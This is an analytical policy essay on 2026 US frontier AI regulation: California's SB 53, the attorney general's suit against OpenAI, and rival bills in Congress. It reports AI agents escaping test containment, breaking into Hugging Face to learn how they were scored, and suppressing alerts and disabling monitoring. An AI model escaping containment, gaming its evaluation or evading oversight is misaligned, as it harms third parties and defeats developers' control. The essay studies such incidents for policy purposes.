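In September 2026 the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 when it released its Astra models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and that the Midas Project said the company had not done so. Such a complaint, which before 2026 would have been about a broken promise, is now about a possible violation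 of the law. Only the attorney general can sue, however, and no penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December.

Incident reporting has worked less well. Pho reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, state officials said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale described above, and the attack caused none of these. Developers don't have to report even the theft of a frontier model's weights unless someone gets hurt or a catastrophe follows, although nobody can get stolen weights back.

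SB 53 requires a report before harm has occurred only when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This comes close to meeting those conditions, but whether it does depends on how the agents did it and on what "materially" means.

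SB 1047 would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, because it defined an incident as an event that increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener now says that choosing the narrower SB 53 was a mistake. He has a good argument, because legislators excluded the near misses that regulators could learn most from when they limited SB 53 to actual harm. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

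The public does not know how many incidents companies have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state won't publish its first summary until January 2027, with the companies' names removed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that recent incidents became known through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies responsible and the companies that were broken into. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the July attack, but GovAI notes that EU rules, like the state laws, don't require an independent investigation. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) similarly criticizes the state laws for not specifying what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a company must keep.

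In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models breach during development or testing. This would help victims who don't know that an AI system has broken in, but it would have changed little in July, when Hugging Face discovered the attack and told OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says the company had opposed the law, but Lehane wrote two weeks later that OpenAI had supported it.

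### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and an 1872 public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53 in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

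Bonta makes two main allegations. He says that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant monitoring of its experiments while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. He also says that testing such models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, like a factory polluting a river, because it endangers everyone who depends on computers connected to the internet. According to Boone, OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

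California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be at most $400,000. If it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be far higher. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would steer AI more directly than a penalty of either size.

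The attorney general's investigation has already produced more information about loss of control than SB 53 has made public. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta had served a subpoena on 30 September, and complains that the company responded mostly with public material and redacted messages. An investigator with legal powers can evidently learn things that a narrow reporting duty leaves out, though it took a well-publicised attack to start this investigation.

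### Disclosure first

Supporters of the state laws say that governments should require information from companies before requiring particular safeguards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53 for similar reasons. Companies report what they find, and legislators can then write rules for dangers that have appeared. Support from these two free-market groups suggests that disclosure is easier to defend politically than the duties in SB 1047.

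*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma", which is close to Collingridge's. Disclosure lets a government learn about the risks without committing to a particular safeguard. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early decisions, such as how much detail to demand in a framework, to shape its approach for years. They also accept that the state needs better evaluators, fuller information about serious incidents and an answer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Ziosi's co-authors include Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group and has since joined Anthropic, so they are partly defending their own idea.

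One objection to starting with disclosure is that it leaves dangerous conduct lawful in the meantime. Suppose a company's tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company's framework allows the release, it can publish an accurate summary, release the model and still comply with SB 53. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release if the risk was unreasonable.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, adds in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check what companies publish. ARI expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents, but the final amendments removed protection for contractors. ARI also quotes Newsom as saying SB 53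 "does a little, not enough".

California's suit partly answers the objection, because older laws on deception and nuisance still apply to AI companies, so conduct that SB 53 permits may still be unlawful. But courts usually act after the damage is done, and nobody yet knows whether judges will accept that a badly secured experiment is a public nuisance. Such suits also give companies a reason to promise less, since Bonta relies heavily on OpenAI's own statements about safety. Compulsory publication limits that temptation, because a company must still publish a framework, even if it makes the framework vaguer.

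Starting with disclosure makes sense where officials don't know enough to write stricter rules, provided the law collects the right information. SB 53's frameworks are useful, but its incident reports are badly designed, because a state that wants to learn about catastrophes before they happen cannot wait for injuries. A single incident revealed this mistake, and it is easy to correct, since even OpenAI has asked for a broader reporting duty. In September 2026 the legislature also sent Newsom two bills that would lay the groundwork for outside checks: SB 813, on qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors.

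From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, which determine the law's scope. The department can only recommend changes, so each one needs a new law. The European Commission can change its threshold itself, although it has been slow to do so.

### The dispute over preemption

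Opponents of state regulation want preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Congress has so far refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt at preemption failed later that year. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order in which he warned of a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes (quoted in UC Davis Graduate School of Management, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus*).

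Three months later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed draft. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. It would put duties similar to those in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws into federal law, and state attorneys general could still enforce them. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

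People who want one national standard object to separate state laws on grounds of cost and democracy. On cost, the Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, warns that a company could face 51 different laws on the same activity, with the heaviest burden on start-ups. On democracy, Thierer told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that one or two large states could in effect set policy for everyone, because national companies follow the strictest rules. He said more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York.

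The argument about cost is weak against frontier laws because only three states have passed one, the three laws are similar, and the revenue threshold exempts start-ups from their main duties. States differ much more in how they regulate the use of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) counts 14 states that passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of the year, eight of them under full Republican control. The House draft would leave laws of this kind alone, so most of the patchwork would remain even though the draft would override the frontier laws, on which states mostly agree.

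Thierer's point about democracy is stronger. A developer in San Francisco sells the same model in every state, so a California rule on how it builds that model affects Texans who never voted for the rule. But Texans don't vote on the company's own decisions either, and Congress could replace California's rule with a federal one.

Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not acted. By early December 2026 it had passed no binding law on frontier safety, though members had introduced several bills that autumn. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn today's minimum standard into a maximum. Lehane is more open to a national standard but also wants states to keep passing laws until Congress acts. He argues that if states converge on common rules, Congress can later adopt them nationwide, which he calls "reverse federalism".

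Many critics of preemption would accept it on certain terms, so the two sides are closer than they sound. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* would allow it if the federal rules were strong enough and overrode state laws only on the specific matters they covered. The House draft's three-year limit also avoids the worst feature of Section 230, the lack of an end date, which has let it block conflicting state laws since 1996. But three years is a long time in AI, about the time between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos. If another incident in those years exposed a gap in the federal rules on development, only Congress could close it.

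SB 53 already provides a milder way to avoid duplication. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal system of incident reporting in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict, and must withdraw its approval if that changes. But SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a Californian city could not set its own rules on this, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did for gene splicing in 1977.

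## Federal action in Washington, 2023 to 2026: orders, promises and bills

The federal government has far more power over AI companies than any state, but from 2023 to 2026 it used that power mostly through executive orders and agreements with the companies. A president can issue an order without Congress, and the next president can revoke it just as easily.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to CSIS, safety was then a priority for many politicians and developers, and OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models. The order was much milder than a licensing scheme. Anyone training a model using more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological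 sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. He used the law to demand information and did not claim a power to block a model's release. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back as president and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

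The reporting duty probably had little effect in that time. Few training runs were large enough to trigger it, and xAI released Grok-3, one of the first models known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, a month after the revocation. The companies' reports were confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether officials learned anything important from them.

Two parts of Biden's policy lasted longer. One was the 10^26 threshold, which lawmakers also used in California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a federal bill of July 2026. This is a small case of path dependence, in which officials picked a threshold that almost nobody had reached and later lawmakers copied it, partly because companies already knew it. Its long use isn't evidence that AI becomes dangerous at that threshold.

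The other was a testing institute, the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up following the order. It sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before release, and that autumn the institute and its British counterpart tested models from both companies. The Trump administration kept the institute, but in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security and on comparing American models with foreign ones.

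Leicht's advice to build institutions before writing strict rules seems sound here. An administration that disliked AI regulation scrapped the reporting duty on its first day but found a use for people who could test models. Congress had still not established CAISI in law, however, so a commerce secretary could close it or change its purpose. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

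### Federal review before release

For most of 2025, the Trump administration put more effort into stopping state AI laws than into federal safety rules. It changed course in early June 2026, about two months after Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos, when Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day federal review. Participation is voluntary, as the two members of Congress behind a draft AI law explained in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

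Companies may find the voluntary review hard to refuse in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the administration's current approach to a system in which a model needs approval before release. It appeared in Transformer, a newsletter that favours strong AI rules, but the government's conduct supports the comparison. The government's export letter on Mythos and Fable led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone, and any company thinking of ignoring a federal reviewer will remember that.

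Thirty days is about a third of the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones, so the delay to a developer is noticeable but bearable, especially if the review overlaps with the company's own tests. The larger problem is the lack of a statute. A statute can set out what a model must pass, who decides and how a company may appeal. An informal system leaves cautious developers to guess what is required and gives a president room to favour some companies over others. It also depends on who is president, as Order 14110 did.

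### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. The evaluation group METR investigated, and its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

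The incident gave politicians an example of something that campaigners had described only as a possibility, although nobody died and the agents had no plan to harm the public. It came from a leading American company instead of a criminal or a foreign state, and it happened before release, during the kind of testing that most safety proposals rely on.

Members of Congress reacted within days. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act that same week, and in the announcement Representative Erin Houchin cited the escape as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). On 23 July Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies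 would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A month later Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Work on this legislation began before the break-in. Obernolte and Trahan had published a long draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in early June, and a bill like FRONTIER takes more than two days to write. Older bills had contained many of the same ideas. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Congress that ended in January 2025, would have created a safety review office in the Commerce Department. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress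 would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasted their proposal with the existing patchwork of voluntary commitments. Neither bill passed.

After July, members of Congress could propose stricter bills and still expect colleagues to take them seriously. By mid-September, the Republican majority leader of the Senate was negotiating over a power to block models. The break-in contributed to this change, but so did an open letter in July from employees of AI companies and public warnings in September from AI executives.

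### The accord and other promises

The White House first responded with a set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the administration's task force set dates for carrying out the accord, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

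The commitments are voluntary, and the accord sets no penalty for missing a date. Companies are also supposed to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, which is an odd order. Few auditors may be available. California's legislators had planned to give the profession until 2030 to grow, but the White House has allowed three months from the signing. A company can easily find an accounting or security firm in that time, but the firm may not know how to check whether a model could deceive its developer.

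The accord has advantages over a law. It took effect at once, it covers the main American developers, and it will produce some experience with outside audits before Congress has to decide what to require. A broken promise can also have legal consequences, since California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company misled the public about its safeguards. It is unknown whether a court would treat a breach of the accord the same way.

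Earlier promises give reason for doubt. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was little more than 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so these scores understate what they did, but companies are under little pressure to keep promises that outsiders cannot check.

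Anthropic is a more telling example because it had promised more than most. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics of the company raised this in a public statement in November, which The Next Web (2026) covered in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The promise was always going to be hardest to keep when a pause was needed, because a developer that stops alone loses customers and staff while its rivals carry on.

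Two months after dropping its promise to pause development, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from general release, though no promise or law required it to. The company was evidently still willing to be cautious. But restricting access to a finished model is a much smaller sacrifice than halting work on the next one, and a company's promises are a poor guide to whether it would halt. Only something that also binds its competitors would make a pause practical.

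A coalition of campaign groups had made a similar point in a letter to the Senate two weeks before the accord, published by ARI (2026). They wrote that voluntary agreements had made AI development more visible but would fall short without binding federal standards, and that the government should set those standards instead of the companies. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group focused mainly on marriage and children.

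### From the June draft to the December bills

The bill that Obernolte and Trahan worked on shows how quickly the debate moved. Their June draft dealt mainly with disclosure and audits, and would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST, authorised $100 million a year for it and put it in charge of licensing private auditors, which the draft called independent verification organisations.

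The July version, the FRONTIER Act, gave the job to a new under secretary of commerce. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes three sets of regulations that this official would have had to write within 180 days, including minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and rules for the auditors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill's three tiers of duties. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have had to publish basic information and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have needed a published safety framework and a yearly audit. The highest tier was for "very large" developers.

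This revenue threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, so it would cover a well-funded laboratory that had only begun to sell its products. The July bill corrected the worst flaw in SB 53 by counting loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights as critical safety incidents even if no one had been hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in under this definition. The bill also added an emergency power and limited its override of state law to three functions.

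By December Trahan had revised FRONTIER again. The new version gives the government power to block dangerous models and does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte introduced the July bill, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, but he is not formally a sponsor of the new one. Trahan says they are still talking. The changes made the bill more attractive to safety groups, but they may also be why it lost the House Republican most knowledgeable about AI policy.

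In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had been negotiating a different bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the bill's terms. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the tests, and by mid-September they had not published a text.

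Two more bills followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The next table uses the analysis by Hashim and colleagues to compare both bills with the revised FRONTIER Act.

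| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Schiff | Trahan |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
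| What a model must satisfy | Safety standards set by the government | Conditions for a licence | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to block | Commerce secretary can stop a release that seems unacceptably dangerous | No release without approval | Government can block dangerous models |
| Pacing | Regulator can limit how fast abilities grow | Not addressed directly | Not addressed directly |

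MONITOR is the clearest example of requiring approval before release. Officials who can only block a release must notice the danger and act in time, and if they are understaffed or slow, the model comes out anyway. A slow licensing office instead delays safe models along with dangerous ones.

But approval before release would not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI had not released anything. SAFE would do better because its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. However, the agents escaped during a test, so a law that requires more testing could create more chances to escape unless it also sets rules for containment. Subramanyam's proposal aimed at this problem, and it belongs in any of the three bills.

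The choice between government and private testers is partly about staff. Private organisations can hire faster and pay more, and several already test frontier models. But a verifier that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. Government evaluators inside a company avoid this conflict of interest and see far more than a visitor would, but they can come to share the company's outlook. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rotates its resident inspectors at nuclear power plants after some years for this reason.

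SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. At present, a victim such as Hugging Face would probably have to prove that the developer had been careless, which is difficult when the evidence is on the developer's computers. This kind of rule is better suited to damage on the scale of Hugging Face's than to a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer.

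SAFE's most unusual provision would let CAISI limit the pace of AI development. CAISI could require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit the computing power and other resources it uses to develop new models. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of that development, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. In November, Amodei (2026) had asked Congress for legislation to slow the frontier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. None of the policies in earlier sections gives an official such direct control over the speed of AI development. The chip controls come closest, but they apply only to foreign countries.

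The sponsors say SAFE would set minimum rules that states could exceed. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also mentions civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text, so these details may change.

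### What an 18-month delay would mean

The commerce secretary would get SAFE's emergency power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Anthropic gave governments a deadline of the same length in October 2024, and it ran out in the month the company restricted Claude Mythos.

Epoch AI's figures give a more systematic estimate. It reported in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the best score would rise by about 21 points in 18 months. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. When the evaluators began work, the best models would therefore be about as far ahead of those available when the law passed as GPT-5 was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

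The inputs to AI development suggest a similar jump. If training runs kept growing and training methods kept improving at the rates estimated by Epoch AI and the source used by the Centre for Future Generations, developers would have the equivalent of about fifty times as much compute after 18 months. The table shows the growth in each.

| Measure | Yearly growth | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
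| Best score on Epoch AI's index | 14 points | 21 points |
| Compute in the largest training run | 4.6-fold | About 10-fold |
| Efficiency of training methods | 3-fold | About 5-fold |

These trends may not continue, and a gain of 21 points on an index is weak evidence about any particular danger. A skill such as designing a pathogen might improve suddenly or hardly at all. The delay also adds to the time Congress takes to pass the bill. If Congress passed SAFE in June 2027, which would be quick, most measures would start in December 2028, a month after the next presidential election. A new president could not revoke a statute as Trump revoked Biden's order, but could appoint officials with little interest in enforcing it. Long before the evaluators started work, anyone could probably download an open-weight model as capable as today's best.

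Some delay is reasonable because a new regulator has to hire people, write standards and give companies time to adapt. The European Union postponed its high-risk rules because the standards weren't ready, and a shorter deadline in SAFE might also have to be postponed. But some measures don't need standards. California's reporting rules took effect about three months after Newsom signed SB 53, and Congress could start incident reports and access for evaluators almost as fast. Starting these early would also help the commerce secretary use the emergency power, which would be available from the first day but requires someone to identify which models are dangerous.

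### Why Congress has not passed a bill

Dozens of AI bills were before the two chambers of Congress in September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 16 September, members of both parties urged House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

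The bills had little time to pass. Most members of Congress spend the autumn of an election year campaigning, and unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. On 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Twelve weeks later, Schiff's was the only Senate bill among the three that Hashim and colleagues considered serious, and it had no Republican sponsor. Schiff introduced it a month before it would expire, so he must have meant it as a starting point for the next Congress.

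Many people can also block a bill. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump will still be able to veto what they pass. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House in June as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The White House's own review of models suggests that it has softened since, but an administration can support having a power and still oppose a law that limits how it uses that power.

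Preempting state laws makes agreement even harder, because many Republicans and most companies want it, while most safety groups want stronger state laws to stay in force. Either side could reject a bill it otherwise liked over this issue.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors have also begun to spend heavily on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, with over $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports a single national framework and opposes separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which backs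 candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Callander's account of the cryptocurrency industry suggests that a group spending this money doesn't need to defeat many candidates, because other politicians will notice what happened to the first one and avoid the subject. This is very hard to prove, since a politician who stays quiet for that reason won't admit it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. No federal safety law passed, but the proposals became much stricter during the months when spending peaked, so the money did not keep politicians away from the topic. An article in Transformer's series on the 2028 election, which Hashim and colleagues summarise, predicts that AI spending in that campaign will far exceed what the groups spent in the midterms.

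Companies can also influence a law by helping to write it. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act of July and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. He also feared that passing it would leave no appetite for a stronger law later. A company can legitimately help draft a law it expects to be bound by, since few people know as much about frontier models. But this draft came from the developer with the strongest reputation for wanting regulation, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that a company that supports regulation in general will support a particular rule.

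### Expertise and definitions

Few members of Congress know much about AI. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) admitted that he was "far from an expert" after what he said were four years of learning about it from companies and researchers, and he was not sure that all his colleagues had done the same. Congress can leave technical decisions to an agency, as all three December bills do, but the agency then faces the same shortage of expertise. The $100 million a year in the June draft would pay for several hundred specialists, far more than the 36 people in the European AI Office's evaluation unit, but AI companies pay experienced researchers many times a federal salary. SAFE would need the most government staff, because it would place evaluators inside every frontier company.

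Some of what these evaluators would regulate has no agreed meaning, most importantly recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a policy framework that describes it as AI development "itself accelerated by AI", and says that early signs are already visible. Any company whose engineers write code with a chatbot would fit that description. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have CAISI track how AI systems "autonomously research and develop" later models. This wording is much narrower, and a company could avoid falling under it by having a person approve each step without really checking the work.

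The executive branch added to the confusion on the day of the September accord, when Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" (the law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Researchers use that term for AI far more capable than people, and some of them want governments to ban it. The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, but the drafters of any future law or treaty restricting "superintelligence" will now have to specify that it doesn't cover ordinary AI such as spam filters.

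SAFE's limit on the growth of abilities would need even more precision. An official would have to choose a measure of ability, decide how fast it may rise and prove in court that a company had exceeded the limit. Companies would have an incentive to hold back on any fixed set of tests while improving elsewhere. Limits on inputs such as compute are easier to check, but they would become outdated, as the European threshold has. SAFE would let CAISI use either kind of limit and change it without a new law. Whitesides's much more modest bill has the advantage that CAISI could begin measuring how much AI research is automated before anyone has to decide how much to allow.

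## Competing strategies for getting it right

The rival bills in Congress stem from disagreements about how much anyone can know about AI's future and how fast governments may have to move. People who have thought hard about this recommend five strategies. Governments could rely on existing law and markets, strengthen society's defences, build up expertise before regulating, require tests and block dangerous releases, or slow the technology down.

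### Light-touch rules

One argument for light rules is that regulators don't know enough about how AI will develop. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) points out that the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act was over 100 pages long but never used the words "large language model" or "generative". Early American state laws dealt with other uses of AI, such as software that assesses job interviews. Rules can also make AI less safe. Bryan and Teodoridis think larger models may prove easier to understand and control, in which case a limit on size would hold back the safer design.

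They cite nuclear power as a historical warning. Engineers were studying dozens of reactor types in the 1950s, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". This restriction helped entrench light-water reactors, although other designs looked more promising.

Bryan and Teodoridis would therefore rely mainly on liability and restrict in advance only harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, hold similar views. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) would add rules where markets clearly fail or where legal uncertainty holds back useful development. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) wants one federal law that overrides state rules. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written after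 the midterm elections, Londono (2026) argued that the threat of a presidential veto would push Congress towards a light version of such a law.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reply that nobody would leave private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. In their view, people who want to leave AI to the market implicitly assume that it won't become that powerful. Liability is also weakest for disasters that would bankrupt the company responsible.

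Defenders answer that they don't propose doing nothing. For Londono, a light touch means avoiding rigid rules, and the Cato Institute accepts that problems such as cybersecurity may need specific ones. This concedes a lot, because a model that can find thousands of serious software flaws, as Claude Mythos did, is a specific and foreseeable danger that a test before release could catch. It meets Bryan and Teodoridis's own standard for a rule in advance. Their approach makes more sense for the many uses of AI whose harms nobody can yet describe.

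### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also doubt that restricting models works, but they want governments to do much more. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because people and firms had to reorganise around it. They argue that misuse is hard to stop at the model because the model lacks context. A request for a persuasive email, for example, doesn't show whether the email will be used to sell something or to steal a password. Defences further along, such as mail filters and secure logins, have a better chance of stopping misuse.

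Narayanan and Kapoor would start by helping defenders use AI to find and fix software flaws, collecting incident reports, and protecting whistleblowers. They would also encourage competition, including from open-weight models, so that one company's failure doesn't affect everyone. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few organizations because they think such restrictions are hard to enforce and likely to create single points of failure. A major advantage of their approach is that a patched computer is safer against every model, including one downloaded from a Chinese laboratory.

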